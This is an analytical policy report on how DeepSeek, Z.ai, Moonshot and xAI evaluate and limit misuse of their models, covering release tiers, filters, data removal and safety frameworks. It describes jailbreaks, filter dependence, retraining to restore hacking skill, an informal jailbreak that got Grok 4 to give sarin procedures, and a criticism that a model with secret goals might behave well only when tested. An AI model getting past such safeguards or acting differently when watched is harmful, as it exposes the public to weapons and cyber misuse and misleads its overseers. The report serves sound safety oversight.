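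DeepSeek tested R1 on six standard safety benchmarks and on one of its own, which divides harms into four domains and 28 subcategories. It also compared R1's safety across languages and tried to jailbreak it, counting unsafe answers and refusals with and without a filter. A companion summary, *Chapter 11 of DeepSeek-R1*, reports that R1 relied heavily on the filter to resist jailbreaks. The filter doesn't come with the weights, so R1's "superior" safety rating applies to DeepSeek's own service, and the model people downloaded is rated "moderate".

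The comparison with GPT-4o also makes R1 look safer than it was. R1 reasoned about as well as o1 and much better than GPT-4o, so jailbreaking R1 could give an attacker more help. Guo and colleagues warn that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that its stronger reasoning makes such plans more workable. They add that fine-tuning a public model further could compromise its protections.

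The supplement is a useful account of ordinary harms, but it has no section on whether R1 could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Some benchmark questions may touch on these subjects, but a refusal rate only measures how often the model declines to help, not how much it could help once someone has removed the refusals. OpenAI had tried to measure that capability in o1 before releasing it.

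### The evaluation that DeepSeek kept private

DeepSeek may have tested its models for safety risks without publishing the results. The South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of its systems for frontier risks. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, relayed the report and added that the evaluation's scope and timing were unknown and that attempts to get a comment from DeepSeek had failed.

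If the report is right, DeepSeek took these risks more seriously than its publications suggest. But outsiders can't learn much from a test without knowing which models it covered, what the results were or whether they affected a release. Experts cited by DIGITIMES say Chinese companies are discreet because the authorities are vigilant about AI threats and the companies don't want to damage market confidence. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish risk assessments, partly to support fundraising. Commercial motives might therefore help explain both the Chinese companies' discretion and the American companies' disclosures.

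DeepSeek didn't regularly report on safety after the R1 report. It released V3.2 in December 2025 and described it as only slightly behind the best American models. *The problem with DeepSeek*, in the newsletter Transformer, reported that the company didn't appear to have tested V3.2 for safety before release, though it may have done so privately. V4 followed in April 2026. *DeepSeek V4*, an independent review written three days later, found that the model's technical report didn't discuss safety.

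By then DeepSeek's models were capable enough for this silence to matter. CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro, which it tested that month, was about eight months behind the frontier. That would put it near the best models of August 2025, around when the leading developers were adding protections against biological misuse. The estimate covers general capability, so the gap in biology may have been larger or smaller.

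In the autumn, DeepSeek changed course and commissioned Concordia AI to test an updated version of the model. The results came out in late November as Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two had agreed the fee in advance. The assessment was the first public, commissioned evaluation of a DeepSeek model to cover weapons and cyberattacks. The policy came out a week later.

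### The policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing systemic risks. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation (such as persuading or deceiving people on a large scale) and loss of control (including models that copy or improve themselves). ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that DeepSeek refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework.

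The most detailed news account is *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), from the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. For each risk, DeepSeek's testers must ask, in order, what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that DeepSeek treats a model that can deceive people differently from one that also tends to. This distinction makes sense for loss of control, but it is much less reassuring for misuse, where the bad intentions come from the user, who can retrain a downloaded model to be more cooperative.

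DeepSeek then compares the model with existing open-weight models and with the leading closed models, and uses the comparison to place it in one of three tiers. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) stresses that DeepSeek assigns the tier separately for each risk area. A model with mediocre overall scores can therefore still face restrictions if it is unusually good at hacking.

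| Tier | Capability in the risk area | What DeepSeek must do before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Carry out a red-line analysis, apply safeguards, test without filters, consider a staged release and get the ethics committee's approval |
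| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Show through a red-line analysis that there is a safety margin, record it internally and get the ethics committee's approval |

In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek assesses how close the remaining risk is to a level it considers intolerable. It can publish an L3 model's weights only if it finds a margin between the two. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists several options if DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, including pausing the release, switching to another version of the model and removing the dangerous capability. Of these, only removal could make the same model safe enough to publish, but it would have to withstand an attacker's attempts to restore the capability, and unlearning often doesn't.

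Approval to offer a model through DeepSeek's own service doesn't count as approval to release its weights. This may be the most important change in the policy, because DeepSeek had usually done both. It could now sell access to an L3 model behind filters for years without publishing the weights. It would then have to protect them, and the policy includes security measures against theft and unauthorised release.

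DeepSeek also promises to test every open-weight candidate without the filters that protect its service. This is a clear improvement on R1's superior rating, which depended on the filter. It is still a weaker test than the worst-case retraining in the companion to the Shanghai framework, because removing the filters leaves the model's refusal training in place.

DeepSeek's safeguards come in three layers. It filters dangerous material out of the training data and trains the model to behave safely, adds filters to its own service, and publishes information and terms of use with open weights. For L2 models, it prioritises measures that still work after release. Filtering the training data has the best chance of doing that. The licence has very little chance, because even stricter terms, which might deter a company, won't deter someone planning a biological attack. DeepSeek counts licence terms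 among its protections, yet it publishes most of its models under the MIT licence, which in its standard form lets people use the software for any purpose.

Finally, DeepSeek promises a model card with every release of a general-purpose model. In each card, DeepSeek must confirm that it evaluated the model under the policy, name the risk areas covered, summarise the results (including any from outside testers) and give its reasons for releasing the model. This is the easiest promise for outsiders to check, because anyone will be able to see whether the next major model's card omits its biology results.

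With this policy, DeepSeek has reached the second level of convergence, a written framework. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek a failing grade in the summer, too early to reflect the change.

### How DeepSeek would class a model

DeepSeek released V4 Pro 0813 before publishing the policy. Concordia AI compared the model with GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, Kimi K3 from Moonshot and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, and found that its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and the best closed models in every area tested. Under the policy, those results would put the model at L1 for all four of DeepSeek's risks, and DeepSeek could publish the weights after a standard assessment.

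Concordia AI found that the model beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might help people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. The model could also help them find and exploit software vulnerabilities, though it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Help with failed experiments could be enough to put a model in the Shanghai framework's yellow zone, but it matters much less under DeepSeek's policy if people can already download a model that gives better help.

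The tier can also depend on the date. The version number of V4 Pro 0813 refers to August 2026, when Z.ai was still withholding the weights of GLM-5.3, so GLM-5.3 would not have counted as an open-weight model. V4 Pro 0813 would have been L2 for cyberattacks that month if no other open-weight model was better at hacking. It would have dropped to L1 once Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3.

Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, adopts DeepSeek's policy and scores its new, stronger model out of 100 in each risk area. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and has no such scale, but numbers make the rule easier to follow.

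| Risk area | Larkspur's model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 70 | 60 | 85 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 50 | 65 | 90 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 40 | 55 | 60 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 35 | 75 | L1 |

The model's cyberattack score triggers the L2 conditions. Larkspur's testers switch off the filters and find that the model can break into poorly defended company networks. The committee decides this is too close to the red line and postpones the release. If the model had scored 85, it would have been L3, and Larkspur would have needed to show a safety margin before publishing the weights.

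A month later, a competitor with no risk policy publishes a model that scores 75. Larkspur's model is now L1 for cyberattacks as well. Larkspur no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval to publish it, although the model can still break into the same networks.

### Should a rival's release change the threshold?

There is a good case for letting Larkspur release its model. Once attackers can download a model that scores 75, withholding one that scores 70 protects few people and deprives others of something useful. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek weighs possible misuse against the benefits of open weights for defenders, who can run a model on their own systems and build safety tools with it. If Larkspur's model gives attackers little they don't already have, those benefits might well outweigh the harm.

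A relative threshold is also easier to apply than an absolute one. Nobody knows exactly how much help with biology is too much, and Shanghai AI Lab couldn't settle the question for most of the 18 models it tested. Finding out which of two models gives more help is simpler. A relative threshold also rightly puts the burden on the developer whose release would make a new level of danger available to everyone. If all developers followed the rule, nobody could publish a model more dangerous than the existing ones without first doing a red-line analysis.

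It also requires relatively little of DeepSeek. A developer that promised to stop at a fixed level while its competitors continued would face strong pressure to abandon the promise, and several leading developers have already weakened theirs. A modest rule might prevent more harm than a strict one because DeepSeek would be more likely to keep it.

But many developers don't follow the rule, and a single careless release changes the threshold for those that do. The red line is the policy's only fixed limit, and DeepSeek doesn't have to carry out a red-line analysis for models in L1, the lowest tier. Once a competitor has published a model well past the line, DeepSeek could publish one just past it and still classify it as L1. DeepSeek does promise to hold back any model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable. That promise could apply to L1 models too, but the red-line analysis they don't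 require is the one most likely to reveal such a risk.

The argument that the damage is already done also depends on the two models being close substitutes, and they may not be. The weaker one might run on a cheap computer while the stronger one needs a data centre. It might have poorer refusal training, or be better at one step of an attack despite a lower overall score, so that a patient attacker would use both. The competitor's model could also be less dangerous than its score suggests, for instance because its developer removed the most hazardous biology from the training data. Larkspur would then be using a fairly safe model to justify releasing a more dangerous one.

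Small increases in risk can also add up over many releases, as the companion to the Shanghai framework notes. 程 reports that DeepSeek's risk estimates have to record the marginal contribution of each release and the cumulative contribution, along with severity, likelihood and uncertainty. Keeping this record is a good idea, but it will only make a difference if DeepSeek decides the total risk at which it would stop.

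The upper threshold also moves. CAISI estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the leaders. If that gap persists, DeepSeek's models will rarely reach L3, however dangerous they become in absolute terms. DeepSeek would treat them as L2, or as L1 if another company had already published something stronger. The companion's rule on marginal risk is similarly lenient towards trailing developers.

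The case against the rule seems stronger to the extent that the rule lets DeepSeek skip a check. A competitor's release can reasonably affect the final decision, since it changes how much harm DeepSeek can still prevent, but it shouldn't determine whether DeepSeek examines the model at all. DeepSeek could solve much of the problem by requiring a red-line analysis for every model above a fixed level of capability, whatever its competitors have published. It could still conclude that publication adds little danger, but it would have to examine the model first and give its reasons.

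### What DeepSeek left out

The largest omission is that DeepSeek hasn't committed to a score at which a model crosses a red line, or to a size for the safety margin. The comparison with other models also leaves a lot of room for judgement. A new model could beat the strongest open-weight model on one hacking benchmark and lose on another, and DeepSeek would have to decide which matters more. The published document is a summary, so the full policy may be more precise, but outsiders can't hold DeepSeek to it without seeing it.

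A new ethics committee makes the decision on L2 and L3 weights. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs, drawn from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also promises to keep the teams that evaluate models independent of those that manage releases. That should protect the evaluators from some pressure, but the committee that acts on their results will include people responsible for building the models and for the products.

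Outside testing is also optional. DeepSeek has to summarise external results in the model card when it has them, but it hasn't promised to get any. It did commission an evaluation from Concordia AI, which is encouraging, and a similar evaluation of every L2 and L3 model before release would make the policy much more credible. Those evaluations would also need to test what people could do by retraining the weights, which the first one couldn't show because it used an API.

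DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish the full analysis behind a safety margin either. If it releases an L3 model next year and reports that the margin is sufficient, readers of the model card would learn the main results and DeepSeek's reasons, but they might not be able to tell whether the margin was wide or whether the committee had argued over it at length. The new disclosure rules apply to future releases, so they don't require DeepSeek to publish the private evaluation that the South China Morning Post reported.

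Liu questions whether AI companies will follow rules they wrote for themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek will likely face that conflict with its first L2 or L3 model, when the committee has to decide whether a company known for open weights should withhold the weights of its best model.

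## How did Z.ai and Moonshot limit models that were good at hacking?

Z.ai and Moonshot both took steps against misuse before DeepSeek published its policy, although neither had published a risk framework. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks because the model was unusually good at hacking. In October, Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and reported how much difference this made. Both companies then published the weights. Moonshot's measure was more durable because it changed the model that people downloaded, but the change was small.

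### Why Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training an existing model, GLM-5.2, further. The model practised tasks in simulated workspaces and earned rewards for succeeding. Some rewards were for finding security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The model got better at finding flaws, as Z.ai intended, but it improved even more at exploiting them. Z.ai writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber ability grew faster than the company expected.

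The card gives these results for GLM-5.3, its predecessor and two leading American models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (developing exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (exploiting flaws, 869 tasks, longer time limit) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

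GLM-5.3 was therefore about as good as the American models at finding flaws and clearly worse at exploiting them. The Italian technology company noze points out in *GLM-5.3* that Z.ai didn't run the American models on ExploitGym itself, so the last row is only a rough comparison. The difference between finding and exploiting flaws matters because defenders also need to find flaws, whereas attackers need a working exploit to break in.

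### What happened during the delay

Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and said it would spend two weeks testing and strengthening the safety controls before publishing the weights. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for a delay before.

Accounts differ on who could use GLM-5.3 while its weights were still unreleased. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that only selected security partners had access, in controlled environments. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written during that period, lists prices for subscriptions and for Z.ai's API. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai reserved the sensitive exploit features for vetted partners, which is the most likely explanation for the difference. Ordinary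 customers could presumably use the rest.

Z.ai also said it had added safeguards that reject malicious requests but allow legitimate security testing. It acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after release.

The model card doesn't report what the partners tested, what they found or what Z.ai changed as a result. By contrast, it covers the model's abilities in detail, including the time limits and the websites the model could reach during the hacking tests. The partners may have found serious problems that Z.ai fixed, or they may have found nothing.

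The timing suggests that the release didn't depend much on the test results. Z.ai set the date before the tests were over, and noze found that the weights appeared on 25 August, three days early. A developer prepared to cancel the release would more likely have said which tests the model had to pass first.

The delay could still have helped defenders by giving maintainers time to fix their software before the weights came out. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects and offered to scan other projects for bugs. But eleven days is very little time for volunteers to repair a complicated program and for all its users to install the update.

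### The licence and the smaller model

The licence for GLM-5.3 lets people use, alter and sell the model freely, with one exception. A company that rents out access to models, and whose group earns more than $10 billion in any twelve months, must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The rule applies to businesses that give customers substantial control over the model, so it exempts companies that build the model into a specific product or pass requests to another host.

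The review could do some good, because a large cloud company might serve the model to thousands of strangers, and Z.ai could insist that it monitor them. But large cloud companies are among the hosts most likely to have security teams already, and the review doesn't cover smaller hosts or criminals who download the weights. The clause may be partly commercial, since the biggest cloud companies could also most easily undercut Z.ai's own service.

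In the same weeks, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, without holding back its weights. It had already offered the model anonymously, as Ox Alpha, on OpenRouter and other platforms. Flash has 321 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.3, so it is easier to run, and its standard MIT licence has no security-review clause. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and GLM-5.3 94,403 times. Flash may well be much less dangerous than GLM-5.3, but the card for GLM-5.3 includes no hacking scores for Flash. Publishing those scores would have strengthened Z.ai's case for treating the two models differently.

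### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial stage. Maier (2026) gives the fullest account of the hacking results in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a newsletter article based on Moonshot's launch post. Like GLM-5.3, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as training went on. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

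Giving a model less practice at writing exploits works differently from refusal training, which leaves the model's knowledge intact. If someone asks for a program that exploits a flaw in Linux, a model with refusal training might be able to write it but decline. A user who gets past the refusal with a jailbreak, or retrains the model to be obedient, can then use its full ability. A model that had less practice may agree to help and then fail, and a jailbreak won't give it the missing skill.

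Removing training data suits open-weight models better than relying on refusals, and Moonshot had reason to use more than refusals. TechInformed reports that British and American government testers found K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

Data removal also affects honest users. A security team can't regain the missing skill by proving who it is, as it could with an account check. It can also make a model worse at ordinary coding, although Moonshot seems to have avoided a large loss. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

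### How much difference did it make?

Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Its test used recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the software's defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

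| Model | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |

The failure rate doubled, but the success rate fell by only about a tenth. The doubling matters most for attacks with several steps. If an attacker needed three exploits in a row, and each worked independently at these rates, the chance of completing the attack would fall from 74% to 53%. But an attacker whose exploit fails can often try again or choose another target, so the real protection is probably smaller.

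Moonshot's new model solved 47.7 percentage points more of the tasks than its predecessor, K3. Without the removal, the gain would have been 57.2 points, so Moonshot prevented only about a sixth of the increase in hacking ability.

*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot could therefore argue that it wasn't trying to make a harmless model. According to Maier, Moonshot argues that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot also put the model below V4.1-Flash, an open-weight competitor. K3.1 Pro had been above V4.1-Flash before Moonshot cut its hacking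 skills.

The measure worked by that standard, but the standard is relative. Like DeepSeek's release rule, it loosens whenever a competitor releases a model that is better at hacking.

Moonshot keeps its test secret, so these figures are hard to check. Outsiders can run their own tests on K3.1 Pro, but without the unfiltered version they can't measure what the removal achieved. Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing the comparison, because developers rarely show what a model could have done without a safeguard, and these results don't make the safeguard look especially strong.

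### Could someone restore the ability?

Anyone with the weights of K3.1 Pro could try to make it better at hacking by training it further on public records of vulnerabilities and exercises built around them. They would probably succeed if they had enough money and expertise. Moonshot's own results show how much hacking ability depends on later training, since the unfiltered version rose from 33.3% to 90.5%. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench without changing the base model.

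This would be much harder than removing refusals. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so running it takes a lot of hardware, and large-scale reinforcement learning takes far more. A government or a large company could afford that, but most criminals couldn't. They might try cheaper methods, such as training the model on worked examples from a better hacker or giving it manuals to read during an attack. The model can take in about a million tokens (word fragments) at once, enough for several long books.

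None of the accounts of the launch mentions a test of whether retraining could restore the missing skill. The companion to the Shanghai framework recommends this sort of worst-case test before an open release. Such a test would show how long Moonshot's safeguard is likely to last.

The small size of the reduction is a bigger problem than the possibility of reversing it. Few attackers have much reason to reverse it, because the released model already solves 81% of the tasks and V4.1-Flash does slightly better without any retraining.

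Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release early on 5 November, so the company either met its deadline or missed it by hours.

### Delay, data removal or registered access?

By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and they keep the weights private. One early Anthropic programme covered 50 organisations, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Zhipu AI Releases GLM-5.1 Under MIT License*.

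| | Z.ai's delay | Moonshot's data removal | Registered access |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | About two weeks | Until someone retrains the model | As long as the developer keeps the rule and protects the weights |
| What an unvetted attacker gets | The published model, after a wait | A somewhat weaker hacker | A restricted version or a less capable model |
| Whether the developer can tighten it later | No, once the weights are out | No, once the weights are out | Yes |
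| Cost to defenders | A short wait | A somewhat weaker tool | Registration, and possible exclusion |

Registered access is the strongest of the three against misuse. The developer can close an account, and it can restrict a model further if it later discovers that it underestimated the model. Z.ai and Moonshot gave up that option when they published their models.

Limiting these models also hinders defenders. After OpenAI's models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on leading American models had blocked the work. Open weights most help defenders who may never get into a vetting programme, such as a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains old software.

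A more basic objection is that registration is pointless if attackers can download a model that is almost as good. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open-weight models have caught up enough to be extremely useful for attacks. Three days after GLM-5.3 launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that such models would probably make the threat grow much faster, though he was talking about a competitor's product.

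Z.ai's figures suggest that "moot" was too strong in August, when GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than twice as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.3. Registration still kept a considerable advantage from attackers. Because open-weight models keep improving, registration mostly delays attackers, but it delays them by months, compared with less than two weeks for Z.ai's delay.

A developer determined to publish its weights could combine Z.ai's and Moonshot's measures. It could remove much more of the hacking data, have outsiders try to restore the ability, and release the weights only if the outsiders failed. That would be a much stronger safeguard than either company used, although it might make the model worse at coding.

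### Biological misuse

Neither measure dealt with biological weapons. Z.ai gave hacking as its reason for the delay, and Moonshot removed cybersecurity data. The model card for GLM-5.3 includes no test of whether the model helps with pathogens, and the accounts of K3.1 Pro don't mention removing biological data. There is no public sign that either company took a comparable step for biology, though they may have done unpublished work.

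Z.ai had some reason to take one. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, on which GLM-5.3 is based, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with.

Removing training data should also hurt these companies' products least in biology. Moonshot had to separate hacking from the coding skills that its customers pay for, and the two overlap heavily. Few of those customers need a coding assistant that knows how to grow a dangerous virus, so Moonshot could probably remove far more of that material before anyone noticed.

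## How did xAI's risk framework change between 2025 and 2026?

xAI acted against biological misuse a year before Z.ai and Moonshot limited their models' hacking. In August 2025 it put filters on Grok, its family of models, to block help with biological and chemical weapons, and it replaced its draft risk framework with a final one. It revised the framework in December 2025 and again in June 2026. The latest version covers more dangers and contains a firmer promise to hold back an unsafe model. But xAI dropped its numerical limits in June, so outsiders can no longer tell how much risk it would accept.

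Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, between the two revisions (Park, *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, 2026). xAI now does business as SpaceXAI, though the June framework still uses the old name.

### The four versions side by side

| | Draft, February 2025 | Final, August 2025 | Revision, December 2025 | Revision, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Future models not yet in development | xAI's models, such as Grok | Same as August | Frontier models, such as Grok |
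| Risks covered | Malicious use, loss of control | Malicious use, loss of control | Same as August | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Limit for chemical and biological misuse | Example scores only, such as 15% on a virology test | Grok answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Same as August | No published number |
| Limit for cyber misuse | Example scores only, such as 30% on hacking challenges | None | None | No published number |
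| Safeguards named | Refusal training, circuit breakers, filters | Refusal training, system prompts, filters | Same as August | Refusal training, system prompts, filters, monitoring |
| Who is responsible | A "risk owner" for each main area | Risk owners | Risk owners, who also carry out audits | Risk owners |
| Outside review | External testers will attack the safeguards | xAI may show unredacted documents to vetted testers or agencies | Same as August | No section on it |
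| Rule for release | Safeguards are adequate only if scores stay within the limits | xAI balances various factors | Same, with a review before release | xAI will proceed only if the risks are acceptable |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. Circuit breakers interrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce something hazardous. xAI listed circuit breakers as an option in the draft and hasn't named them since.

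No version of xAI's framework names a person or committee with the power to stop a release. Risk owners are responsible for reducing particular dangers, but xAI doesn't explain what happens if one of them objects to a launch. DeepSeek's policy is clearer because it has an ethics committee decide whether to release the weights of its most capable models.

### The missed deadline and the release of Grok 4

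xAI's February draft used placeholders instead of final limits. For the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus laboratories, the limit was "X%", with 15% as an example. Expert virologists had averaged 22.1%, and the best AI models had already reached 35.4%. xAI treated the limits as a check on whether its safeguards were adequate, so it presumably meant Grok's scores with the safeguards on, in which case Grok could have passed by refusing to answer even if it knew a great deal of virology.

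xAI promised an updated version within three months, which would have been May 2025. It took about six.

xAI still had no final framework when it released Grok 4 in July. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) pointed out that xAI had agreed in Seoul to be open about its models' capabilities and risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless". Google and OpenAI had also released models before their safety reports that year, but most leading developers had published at least some safety information about their strongest models, while xAI had published none.

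The draft wouldn't have stopped Grok 4's launch even if xAI had followed it fully. It applied only to models not yet in development, and xAI (2025) said in a disclosure attached to the December framework that Grok 4's training began in about September 2024. The Seoul commitments had no exception for models already in development.

### What xAI settled in August 2025

xAI (2025) published the final *Risk Management Framework* on 20 August. For biological and chemical weapons, it identified five steps at which to withhold detailed help:

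- planning an attack
- evading controls on supplies and equipment
- obtaining or producing dangerous agents
- learning what makes a pathogen spread or kill
- carrying out the laboratory methods

xAI worked these out with specialists at several organisations, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND. Filters watch conversations for these topics and return a short refusal.

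xAI and SecureBio also wrote a set of biology and chemistry questions, some harmless and some restricted. A model is fit for release if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. If there were 1,000 of them, Grok could answer 49 and pass.

The new test was better than the draft's approach to biology because it separates the questions xAI wants to block from those it doesn't. To score below 15% on a virology exam, as the draft proposed, a knowledgeable model would have had to turn away legitimate virologists along with everyone else. xAI went backwards on hacking. It dropped the example limits without replacing them, because outside testers had found its models worse than a human professional at combining several exploits in a realistic attack. In the meantime, it relied on Grok's ordinary refusals.

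Other promises became weaker. In the draft, xAI promised to "immediately notify" law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm. Under the August version, it "may notify" them if it decides this is warranted. xAI also dropped its promise to have outside experts attack the safeguards. It kept an exception from the draft that would let it release a model despite a bad result if it expected the benefits to outweigh the risks.

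### The first model card

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) came out on the same day as the framework, more than a month after the model. In it, xAI admits that earlier versions of Grok had been willing to help with serious crimes.

xAI tested Grok 4's knowledge with the safeguards removed. The version sold to developers scored 60% on the text-only questions of the virology test, and the consumer version scored 71%, about three times the average for human experts. Grok 4 also beat experts at finding planted mistakes in laboratory protocols. xAI therefore couldn't argue that the model was too ignorant to be dangerous, and it relied on safeguards instead. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all adopted the same position within the previous three months. On this one point, xAI was hardly behind the leaders at all.

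To test whether Grok 4 refused harmful requests, xAI wrote thousands that showed clear criminal intent, in six languages, and had another AI model grade the replies. Grok 4 answered almost none of them, and at most 1% when xAI added jailbreaks. These low rates were credited largely to the system prompt, which told Grok what to refuse and warned it about jailbreaks. Grok 4 was less reliable as an agent, accepting 14% of the harmful tasks in a test called AgentHarm.

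xAI also reported filters against biological and chemical weapons on all its products, but not how often they worked. Nor did it give Grok 4's result on the restricted questions, the only test with a limit for misuse in the new framework. Readers couldn't tell whether Grok 4 had met the limit. This improved in November, when xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) measured how often the filters missed requests for restricted knowledge.

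### Stein-Perlman's criticism

Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that follows developers' safety practices. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, published there, he argues that the August framework does very little to reduce risk.

Stein-Perlman mainly criticizes xAI's limit for loss of control. xAI would release a model if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie. Grok 4 passed with a rate of 43%. In one MASK question, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. He objects that such lies have almost nothing to do with whether a model secretly pursues its own goals, and that a model with secret goals might behave well whenever it suspected a test. He also thinks the 50% limit is far too lenient, especially since evasive answers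 don't count as dishonest.

That argument is convincing, but it concerns loss of control. Stein-Perlman considers misuse through a developer's own service a relatively small problem and deals with it in an appendix. His objections there matter more for misuse safeguards:

- xAI doesn't explain whether the 1-in-20 limit applies with or without jailbreaks. A fixed list of questions is also a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do. Someone who finds one jailbreak that always works can use it every time, however rarely Grok answers the questions on the list.
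- The card relies on safeguards but reports no attempt by human experts to break them. About a week after its publication, Grok 4 still complied with a plain request for detailed procedures for making sarin, a nerve agent. It soon stopped, apparently because xAI had begun filtering certain words.
- xAI has no clear plan for noticing new attacks and responding to them.
- Its claim to be secure against theft by motivated criminals has no evidence behind it. A week after making the claim, Musk said that an engineer had taken the company's entire code.

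Sarin is only one example, and Stein-Perlman tested Grok informally. But a request about sarin was among the most obvious for a chemical-weapons filter to block, and it got through when xAI was reporting a failure rate of about zero.

He also found that xAI had edited the card a day or two after publishing it, without announcing the change or updating the date. The original credited UK AISI with further tests, which found that Grok 4 without safeguards posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models. xAI removed this passage, and nobody has explained why. It kept the statement that third-party tests had found Grok 4's hacking to be below professional level. xAI's own results pointed the same way as the UK AISI finding, so the finding was not especially damaging, but removing it left readers without a named outside source.

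### xAI's case for its approach

xAI argues that nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so it measures a few kinds of behaviour that matter in many scenarios, such as whether Grok gives in to jailbreaks. It then blocks the steps that a weapon-maker would find hardest. This is a sensible way to protect ordinary science. A filter aimed at five steps can leave most of biology alone, and a broad one would obstruct many researchers for every criminal it stopped.

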